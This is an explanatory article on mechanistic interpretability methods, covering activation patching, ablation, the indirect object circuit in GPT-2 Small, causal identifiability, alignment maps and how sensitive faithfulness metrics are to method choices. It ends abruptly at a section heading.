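# When localization results justify further mechanistic study of a model behaviour

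## What localization results are and what a follow-up study asks

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Much of the work on language models begins with localization, which means finding the internal parts, or components, that a given behaviour depends on. A component can be as small as a single neuron or as large as a run of layers. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) calls localization a natural first step, and its definition does not include working out what the components compute.

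Suppose a team has found that intervening on a handful of components changes some behaviour of a model. To explain how those components produce the behaviour, a follow-up study would have to establish what each one computes, where its input comes from and what later components do with its output, which can take months. The team could instead use the location as it stands, for instance to pick the layer at which to monitor the model, or move on to another behaviour. Whether a follow-up study is worth starting depends a good deal on how much the intervention has already established, which is often less than it first seems.

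### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it.

Attention heads and MLP blocks do the reading and adding. An attention head carries information from one position to another. It computes a query vector at the position it writes to and a key vector at every position it may read from. Where the query and key match well, the head gives that position a high weight, or "attends" to it, and carries across a third vector, the value. An MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's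 logit, the more likely the model is to produce it next.

Since components only add to the stream, its content after the last layer is the sum of the input token's vector and the outputs of every head and MLP block. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this additive view as central because it lets researchers split a model's computation into the contributions of single components. A researcher can remove or replace one term and measure how the logits change. But later components read what earlier ones wrote, so removing one term may also change several others.

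### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means replacing a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with zero, an average or a value from another input. If the behaviour gets worse, the model was using the component. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results with zero, perhaps because later components rely on an earlier one's average output as a constant, so they switched to averages. An average over a set of reference prompts keeps what the prompts have in common and deletes what varies between them, so choosing the prompts also means choosing which information to delete.

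Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" produces the corrupted prompt, whose correct continuation is "John". Both prompts are in English, set up a gift, and call for a name, so they differ only in which name is correct. Patching between them therefore identifies the components that affect which name the model predicts, but it doesn't show how the model determines that a name should come next.

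A researcher can patch in either direction. One way is to run the corrupted prompt and copy in a component's activation from the clean run, to see whether this restores the clean answer. The other is to run the clean prompt and copy in the corrupted activation, to see how much damage it does. The usual measure is the margin m between two answers, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". For the restoring direction, the restoration score is

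R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Suppose the margin is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and patching one head into the corrupted run raises it to 2. Then R = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, which means the patch has closed three quarters of the gap.

In the same example, a patch that merely scrambled the model's preference and brought the margin between the two names to 0 would score 0.25, even though it carried no information about Mary. Barez and colleagues, who call this measure counterfactual effect recovery, add that the denominator can come close to zero and that scores in practice can exceed 1 or fall below 0. Averaging over many prompts can hide both problems.

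Damaging the same head can give a very different result from restoring it. For example, copying the corrupted activation into the clean run might lower the margin only from 3 to 2.5, an eighth of the gap. Both results are possible when two heads carry the same name to the output. Restoring either head is then enough to recover the answer, and damaging either one does little because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring one achieves nothing and damaging one ruins the answer. Restoration therefore gives evidence of whether a component alone is enough to bring back the behaviour (sufficiency), and damage gives evidence of whether the behaviour fails without it (necessity). Some models also show self-repair, where later components make up for an ablated one, and results can shift with the choice of corruption and metric.

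A localization result holds for a particular set of prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour as a set of input-output pairs on a specific dataset, and a result that is accurate on one dataset does not in general carry over to another.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

The sentence about Mary and John comes from what is probably the best-known case in the field. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes such sentences. In this task, called indirect object identification, the opening clause contains two names. One returns as the subject of the main clause, and the model should predict the other. Across 100,000 prompts generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the model ranked the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of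 3.56 logits.

They then looked for a circuit, a set of components and connections that carries out the behaviour. Their main tool was path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. It changes a head's output only along its direct routes to a chosen later component and holds all other heads at their normal values, which isolates the head's influence on that component. They worked backwards from the output and first found three heads in the late layers that raised the margin directly. Four earlier heads shaped the queries of those three, which determine where they attend. Two more rounds of patching found the heads that feed those four, and then the heads that feed those. The full circuit had 26 heads in seven classes.

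| Class | Heads | Role that Wang and colleagues assign |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Do the same with the sign reversed, lowering the margin |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
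| Previous Token | 2 | Pass each token's identity one position on, for the Induction heads to use |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over when the Name Movers are missing |

Together the classes implement a short algorithm that finds all the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. The 26 heads are about a fifth of the model's 144, but each belongs to the circuit only at certain token positions, so the circuit includes 1.1% of the model's head-and-position pairs.

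The same study set three tests for the circuit. The simplest is faithfulness, which asks how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces when the researchers ablate the rest. For this they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average over prompts that had three unrelated names, which kept the grammar and removed any information about repetition. The circuit's margin came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of it. Barez and colleagues put the usual figure for circuits at 60–80% of the variance in behaviour, so this is a good score. (They also note that many researchers call a circuit faithful only if it is necessary as well as sufficient, and a reader comparing papers has to check which sense is in use.)

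A high score of this kind does not show that the circuit explains the whole behaviour. When the researchers ablated all three Name Movers at once, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little before, the Backup Name Movers, now did the copying. By a necessity test, the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer are therefore nearly dispensable. The researchers counted eight backups by keeping the unassigned heads whose effect passed a 2% threshold, a choice they say was arbitrary.

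So they added a completeness criterion: if the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should still perform alike after any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both. There were too many subsets to test them all, so the researchers tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, which gave small discrepancies. They also searched for the worst case by building up subsets head by head, and found discrepancies of up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original margin. Those subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the subsets had in common.

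The remaining test, minimality, checks that no head is included unnecessarily. A head passes if there is some set of other heads whose removal makes its own contribution visible. All 26 heads passed, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original margin.

The comparison I would expect a sceptical reader to want is also in the study.

Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of 13 heads, leaving out the Backup and Negative Name Movers and keeping only the clearest Induction and Duplicate Token heads. Its margin came within 0.1 of the full model's, at least as close as the 26-head circuit's, so the researchers could not have told from faithfulness alone which circuit was the better account. Removing heads at random or by class showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the worst-case search.

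### Relevance, role and explanation

A localization result can support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a component matters for a particular behaviour on the prompts tested. A stronger claim is that the component does something specific, such as copying a name. The strongest is that a set of components, with their roles and connections, explains the behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the same three levels as causal relevance, causal role and mechanistic organisation, and argues that each stronger claim needs its own kind of evidence.

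Ablation and patching show whether a component is relevant to a behaviour. A modest follow-up study at this level repeats the intervention on new prompts, with other replacement values and in both directions, and compares the effect with that of intervening on random components. It also checks specificity, the degree to which the intervention changes the target behaviour without changing others. Without that check, a component that the model needs to produce any sensible text will appear to be specific to the target behaviour.

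More interventions of the same kind do little to establish a component's role, because one effect can fit several accounts of what the component does. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. When researchers briefly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream, so its effect was a poor guide to what the silenced region itself contributed. Hu and colleagues propose stating the operation a component is supposed to perform, then using it to predict which later quantities should change, in what direction, and which should stay the same.

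Wang and colleagues did this for several of their classes of attention head. If Name Movers copy whatever they attend to, they should copy names in general. To test this, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through each head's weights as though the head were attending to them perfectly. The correct name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time for Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

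The S-Inhibition heads needed more study because they might send the Name Movers either the identity of the name to avoid or its position. To separate the two, the researchers built prompts in which the identity of the repeated name was original, random or swapped, and its position was original or swapped. They then patched the heads' outputs from each version into normal runs. The resulting margin was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity, with each signal set to 1 when intact and −1 when inverted, and identity set to 0 when random. The formula's average error was 7% of the baseline margin. Both signals therefore affect the margin, and position has more than twice the effect of identity. Ranking heads by patching effect could not have produced this finding, which is a fair example of what a follow-up study can add.

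There is less evidence for the other roles. The researchers checked the Duplicate Token and Induction heads on random sequences of tokens and found the expected attention patterns, but they list further checks on the weights that they skipped for lack of time. Induction heads normally continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B … A" they promote "B". The researchers found that in this circuit these heads instead supply the position of the repeated name. They did not establish how, so the label "Induction head" does not fully explain the heads' role here.

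To explain the behaviour, a study must show how the roles depend on one another and that little else contributes to it. Hu and colleagues again use an animal example. Neurons in both halves of a mouse's motor cortex keep a planned movement ready during a delay. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay ended. Either half could maintain the plan and restore the other. Silencing only one half could not have revealed this arrangement, which resembles the one between Name Movers and their backups.

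An explanation that looks complete can cover rather little of a model's behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard explanation of induction heads in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. They wrote the explanation as a list of paths through the network, then replaced everything that reached the induction heads by other paths with activations from unrelated text. On their scale, 0% means the explanation does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant, and 100% means the model's loss is unchanged on every example. The standard explanation scored 28.2%, and adding paths through heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6%. The scale is strict because errors in opposite directions do not cancel, but the standard explanation still left out more than half of what these heads were doing.

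The account of the indirect object circuit is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues did not explain the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition heads, and they left the MLP blocks out of their analysis even though the model fails the task when they ablate every MLP block after the first layer. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, as they propose, then repeating the correct name as well should confuse it. They tested this prediction by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the subject instead. This supports their account, but they note that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit, and that the S-Inhibition heads behaved on them in a way the analysis had not covered. Later studies have examined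 several of these open questions.

Hu and colleagues expect a study to move back and forth between relevance, role and explanation, and sometimes to find that heads or neurons were the wrong units to study. Researchers now widely agree that locating a component is not the same as explaining the behaviour. Barez and colleagues call localization "a useful starting point for mechanistic understanding, but not a self-contained analysis", because transformers often store and process the same information in several places, so a component with a strong effect may be a small part of the mechanism. Researchers agree less on how good a starting point has to be. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, finds no unified benchmark or standard evaluation protocol for localization methods. Some researchers therefore run several methods on the same behaviour and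 check whether they identify similar components.

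## What causal theory lets an intervention show

Agreement among localization methods on a component is weaker evidence if the methods all rest on the same assumption. For example, two patching methods might both pick out a head because they used the same corrupted prompts. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies when evidence supports a claim about cause and effect, offers ways to state such assumptions, and several recent papers apply it to interpretability. These papers address what kind of claim an experiment can support and whether its results fit only one explanation or many.

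### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a three-rung ladder. The first rung, association, covers whether two things vary together. The second, intervention, covers whether changing one changes the other. The third, counterfactuals, covers whether changing one thing in a particular past case would have changed the outcome. Evidence from a lower rung does not by itself settle a question on a higher one.

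Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the ladder with a language model that refuses some requests and complies with others. If y is whether the model refuses and h is its activations at some layer, the two are associated when p(y | h) differs from p(y), meaning that the activations help to predict refusal. Researchers usually show this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from this layer, but it does not show that the layer computes refusal or that later layers use the information. For example, an earlier layer might represent the prompt's hostile tone, which affects both h and whether the model refuses. Then h would predict refusal without contributing to it. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yanai Elazar and others, which found that a probe's accuracy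 for a property did not correlate with how much the model's performance depended on that property.

Pearl writes an intervention as do(h := h̃), which means setting h to a chosen value and letting the rest of the computation run as usual. The researcher compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate p(y). Ablation and activation patching are both interventions of this kind. If the rate changes, a shared cause such as tone cannot explain the result, because the researcher, not the prompt, set the value. The experiment supports the claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. According to Joshi and colleagues, it does not justify calling the layer *the* refusal mechanism or expecting the same effect on new kinds of prompt.

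The counterfactual question concerns a single run. For example, when a model has complied with a harmful request, a researcher can ask whether different activations would have led it to refuse that same request. A positive answer holds for that run, and extending it to other inputs requires an explanation of the behaviour that covers those inputs.

An average effect can differ from what happens on individual prompts. Suppose an intervention turns 20 compliant answers out of 100 into refusals, and 20 refusals into compliant answers. The refusal rate stays the same, although the intervention changed 40 answers. Joshi and colleagues therefore place necessity on the counterfactual rung. They define a set of components as necessary on a given input if ablating it would have changed the output for that input. A typical patching study reports an average shift, which in their view shows that the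 patched components are sufficient to move the behaviour. They recommend patching in both directions as one practical step towards a claim of necessity.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable, and they list as an open question when patching amounts to a counterfactual test. Interpretability researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, which seems to give them an advantage over doctors, who cannot go back and withhold a drug from the same patient. But researchers must also decide what the rerun should hold fixed, which is harder. Whether the Name Movers in GPT-2 Small are "necessary", for example, depends on whether the experiment lets backup heads compensate. Counterfactuals about concepts are even harder to test. To ask whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, researchers must already know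 which activations represent that recognition, and this is often what the study set out to discover.

### The assumptions behind a patching result

Even if patching some heads changes the answer, concluding that those heads are the mechanism requires further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, name three for activation patching: circuit completeness, pathway exclusivity and metric sufficiency. They distinguish validation from identification, and object that papers tend to report a score, such as the size of the patching effect, instead of explaining why that score picks out this mechanism.

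Circuit completeness is the assumption that the components under study account for every causal route to the behaviour. If it fails, a follow-up study will explain only one of several routes. The explanation may be correct for that route, but it will imply that removing the circuit eliminates the behaviour, when the behaviour may continue by another route. Lin and Liu fault Wang and colleagues for not stating this assumption in their work on indirect objects. This seems a little harsh, since Wang and colleagues tested the assumption directly with their completeness criterion and reported where it failed.

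Pathway exclusivity is the assumption that the patch does not activate a parallel route that is dormant in normal use. This assumption is easy to violate because a patched run mixes activations from two prompts, and the mixture may be unlike anything the model produces by itself. It can activate components that are dormant on ordinary inputs, as happens in the subspace illusion. The patch then has a real effect, but through a route that plays no part in the behaviour the researcher wanted to explain. This is perhaps the most serious of the three failures for someone deciding whether to start a follow-up study, since they could spend months studying a route the model does not normally use. Dormant components can also mislead in the other direction, through self-repair.

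Metric sufficiency means that the measured number reflects the behaviour of interest. For example, a patch might raise the logit margin between "Mary" and "John" from −1 to 3 while "them" keeps a higher logit than either name. The restoration score would be high, but the model would still output "them", and a follow-up study would be explaining a preference between two words that the model does not produce. A refusal score that counts a stock phrase can have the same problem, because a change of wording will register as a change of behaviour.

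Even a large patching effect does not test any of these assumptions. Lin and Liu want researchers who make causal claims to list their assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. Some of this needs no new experiment, such as checking whether the model's most likely output changed as well as the margin.

### Identifiability

A researcher can run the right kind of experiment and still be unable to distinguish two explanations. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine a single value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical errors in the field, applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. It describes an interpretability task by the questions a researcher puts to the network, the kinds of explanation the researcher will accept, and the method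 for scoring an explanation's answers. The task is identifiable if exactly one acceptable explanation has the lowest error. Otherwise several explanations tie, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them.

Explanations can tie because of underspecification, which means the observations don't contain enough information to choose between different models of the data. If every refused prompt in a sample also has a hostile tone, a probe for refusal and a probe for tone will fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates this problem mainly with predictive methods such as probing, and recommends accepting a narrower class of explanations, for example by limiting the complexity of probes.

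A behaviour is overdetermined when several mechanisms in the network are each sufficient to produce it, so a study that finds one of them has not ruled out the others. Overdetermination mainly affects causal methods such as ablation and circuit discovery, and the remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

The paper gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X. A researcher tests candidate circuits for faithfulness by ablating the components outside each circuit to 0. A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the network's output without error. Preferring the smallest circuit gives a worse answer, because it rules out the pair, which is the full account, and leaves a tie between A and B. No rule that treats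 A and B alike can break the tie, because they are interchangeable.

Intervening on the components one at a time does break it:

| Input | Intervention | Full network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | Set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 is the same as patching in A's value from a run on the other input, so a standard patching experiment is enough here. Ablating A or B alone would have changed nothing.

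When some explanation answers every question exactly, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit, and dropping questions can only enlarge it, so a researcher cannot make an explanation unique by testing it less. The example is easy because the interventions that separate the routes are obvious. In a large network, where a redundant route may operate only in certain contexts, finding those interventions is an open problem. Until someone finds them, the honest result is still every explanation that fits. Either route suffices, and the evidence does not show which one the network relies on.

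### An exhaustive search of small networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) enumerates the candidate explanations for networks with a handful of neurons to see how many survive in practice. Nobody can do this for a language model. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, so the two papers are not independent. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The question is which simpler logic gates the network uses to compute XOR, and where.

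They began with circuits, as Wang and colleagues did. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can support several interpretations. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if values above 0.25 count as "on", and AND if the threshold is 0.75. Its activations give no reason to prefer either threshold, and both interpretations remain possible if the rest of the circuit can be interpreted to match.

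The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that could represent its intermediate variables. To test a match, they copied a variable's value from one run into another, in both the algorithm and the network, and checked whether the two gave the same output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree. Although the researchers tried only two algorithms on this network, they found 159 minimal mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This test is more demanding than faithfulness and uses the same sort of intervention that settled the example with A and B, but here it did not single out one algorithm.

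Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they are meant to explain the same behaviour in the same manner but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of the explanations they found are incompatible. A circuit with one unnecessary neuron added would count as a separate circuit, so the total of 85 perfect circuits overstates the number of rival theories. Two different algorithms that both pass every intervention are a more serious problem, because a follow-up study that tested only one of them would have reported a complete success.

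Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the researchers had to skip the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Favouring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

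When one network had to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate instead fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. This gives some hope for language models, which use the same components for a great many tasks. But the problem persisted in a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its final layers, which were small enough to search, contained 3,209 valid circuits, and any valid circuit through the earlier layers could continue into any of them.

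These results all come from toy networks without attention, trained on tasks with very few distinct inputs, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently. They argue that anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale has to show why. That is reasonable, but language models are much larger and learn far more tasks, and the evidence suggests that these two differences have opposite effects on the problem.

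### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

In the XOR experiments, each variable had to correspond to particular neurons. Language models often spread information over many neurons, so researchers commonly look for a variable in a transformed version of the activations. They train a reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, and reserve some of those coordinates for the variable. To intervene, they replace the reserved coordinates with values from another run, convert everything back, and let the network finish running. The score is again interchange intervention accuracy. Most such studies allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate or reflect the space of activations. This restriction follows a widespread hypothesis that networks store concepts linearly, but causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, does not require linear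 maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the method tells us almost nothing if the map can be any reversible function. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it too, there is a map that aligns them perfectly, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
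- At every layer, some setting of the activations will produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to host the algorithm's variables.

The map can behave roughly like a lookup table. Because the activations at a layer uniquely identify the input, the map can compute from them the value that the algorithm's variable should have. Because every output can be produced by some activations, the map can then convert the altered coordinates into activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The map therefore implements the algorithm, and the network need not use it. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. They add that the second and third conditions can fail, though both seem close to true of real models.

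A proof that such a map exists does not guarantee that training will find one, but in Sutter and colleagues' experiments it often did. One task was to decide, given four short vectors, whether the first two are equal to each other exactly when the last two are. With linear maps, the expected variables were easy to find in the first layers of a small trained network and much harder to find in the third. A researcher would naturally report this as a localization result. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. Non-linear maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. However, for an algorithm that begins by copying the first vector, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

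The next experiments tested indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of open language models, at four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Only the two larger models learn the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

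Restricting the map makes it possible for the test to fail, so a success is informative. Sutter and colleagues followed the largest model through training, where it began to manage the task at around step 3,000. Accuracy with the most complex map was near-perfect throughout, even before training began, whereas accuracy with linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end. One would want a measure of the model's mechanism to track performance in this way. The researchers say they are inclined to take the result as support for linear storage but cannot justify the intuition formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn some of the task.

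A search restricted to linear maps could miss some concepts, because there is evidence that networks store some of them non-linearly. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a restricted map may miss the mechanism, an unrestricted map will find any mechanism one looks for, and there is no principled way to choose a point in between. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think the concept is stored linearly.

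Held-out tests offer some independent evidence about a learned map, provided the held-out examples differ from the training examples in a way that matters to the proposed mechanism. The learned maps generalised to unseen prompts built from familiar names, but accuracy was low when the prompts contained names that were absent from training. A map that had captured how the model tracks the order of names should also have worked with new ones. Holding out prompts at random would not have exposed this problem.

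The theorem applies to studies that search for a direction or subspace, and the freer the search, the weaker a high score is as a reason for further work. It gives little reason to doubt the simpler kind of patching, in which a researcher replaces the whole output of an attention head, because that involves no learned map.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One might reply that if several explanations all predict what the model does and all allow people to control it, any of them will serve. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and point out that physics uses both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and treats explanations as simplified models built for a purpose, with no single correct one for a given network.

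Joshi and colleagues object that success on the cases tested may not extend to new ones. They cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. Two explanations that fit every test so far can make different predictions about the next case, and a researcher who has not looked for other explanations will not know where to expect the difference. This is a good argument against relying on a narrow set of tests, but it does not show that an explanation must be unique. Joshi and colleagues themselves accept that different uses need different amounts of precision. Classifying inputs requires knowing the model's variables only up to a linear transformation, steering a concept requires the right subspace, and editing a particular piece of knowledge requires the individual element.

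The pragmatic reply also implies that if all the surviving explanations are equally good for a purpose, a long study to find out which is true adds nothing to that purpose. More work then has to be justified by a wish to understand the network for its own sake, or by a planned use for which it matters which explanation is true. In the network with components A and B, someone who wants advance warning of the output can monitor A without knowing that B exists, but to switch the behaviour off they would need to know about B, because ablating A alone does nothing.

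## How results change with the intervention method

In the toy network with components A and B, ablating A did not affect the output, but patching it could. Researchers have looked for similar disagreements in language models by applying different intervention methods to the same model and behaviour. If a location appears under only one method, it may be an artifact of that method, and months of further work would then be based on weak evidence.

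### Corruption and metric

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) reported what they believed was the first systematic comparison of ways to do activation patching. They corrupted prompts either by replacing the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", or by keeping the words and adding large random noise to the vectors that represent them.

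In 2022, Kevin Meng and others used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, using both noise and swapped words. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak from swapping words was hardly visible. The noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they patched at once. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise result is false, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping words gave the sharper result. But the two GPT-2 XL results together give a much weaker reason to study layer 16 than the noise result alone.

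They also tried to rediscover the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small. They corrupted the repeated name, patched each attention head in turn, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured effects by the probability of the correct name, each corruption method detected 6 of the 13 heads they were looking for, but the two sets differed. Swapping found one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition heads, while noise found no Name Movers and two S-Inhibition heads. Every detected head was in the known circuit, so the main danger was missing heads. When they instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause, almost every method found all three Name Movers.

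Noise may do worse because it disrupts the heads as well as removing information. The Name Movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name on clean prompts, but under noise they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Swapping words preserved the attention pattern, with the two names' roles exchanged. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-Inhibition heads, the whole margin returned under swapping but only about half returned under noise. They call this evidence tentative and recommend swapping words wherever suitable replacements exist.

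The metric also affected which heads were detected. A probability cannot fall below zero, so a head that works against the correct answer can be hard to detect. After the swap, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, and a head needed an effect below −0.027 to count as detected. One of the two Negative Name Movers had an effect of −0.022, so it was missed. Both were detected with the logit margin, which has no such floor.

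On factual recall, the metric changed which token seemed important. With swapped words, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit margin. With noise instead of swapped words, the logit-margin ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect.

Patching several neighbouring layers at once, as Meng and others had done, also made the peak sharper. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or a wide patch may block more of the corrupted information. Either way, the effect can't be attributed to the window's middle layer alone. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first.

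### Faithfulness scores under different ablations

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. It then varied the procedure in several ways and rescored the indirect object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87%.

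| Change to the original procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Ablate heads in the circuit's complement at all token positions, ignoring the positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
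| Take the replacement average over more prompts | Higher |
| Work out a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Substantially higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its connections and token positions, so ablating connections at those positions is the closest test of their claim. The median score in that test was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. This is presumably because some of the ablated connections normally reduce that preference.

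The effect in the last row of the table is purely arithmetic. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. The scores on the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The circuit is too weak on the first prompt and too strong on the second, but these errors cancel when the margins are averaged. This happened on a large scale in the real data, where the middle half of the prompts had scores spread over as much as 50 percentage points and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

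Some of the disagreement between methods is legitimate because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing it with zero removes the position information and breaks the model. Three automatic methods for finding circuits, all of which used or approximated the first kind of replacement, failed to recover the full "correct" circuit when that circuit was defined by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead defined the correct circuit by the first kind of replacement, and had all three methods rank connections, each method recovered it perfectly.

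Researchers studying how GPT-2 Small predicts that a name comes next should replace activations with zero, while those studying only how it predicts which name should replace them with an average. But no such difference in the question explains why a circuit's score would depend on the order of averaging or the number of reference prompts. If a circuit scores well for only one choice of these settings, the score is a poor reason to study it further.

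These results from 2023 and 2024 come from models with at most 6 billion parameters, and most were much smaller. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) give a more recent example from four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the model's estimate towards it. They ranked either the components or the connections by estimated effect. They then kept the top-ranked ones at their values from a prompt without the number and set everything else to its value from the prompt with the number. Average faithfulness across circuit sizes was 0.36 to 0.67 for components and 0.84 to 0.96 for connections, where 1 is the maximum.

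The models, prompts and metric were the same in both cases. A team that ranked only components might have concluded that anchoring was too diffuse to study. Owusu and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that pathways explain the effect better than isolated "biased" components do. The difference may partly arise because connections can be selected individually, while keeping a component means keeping all its connections, useful or not.

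### Redundancy and self-repair

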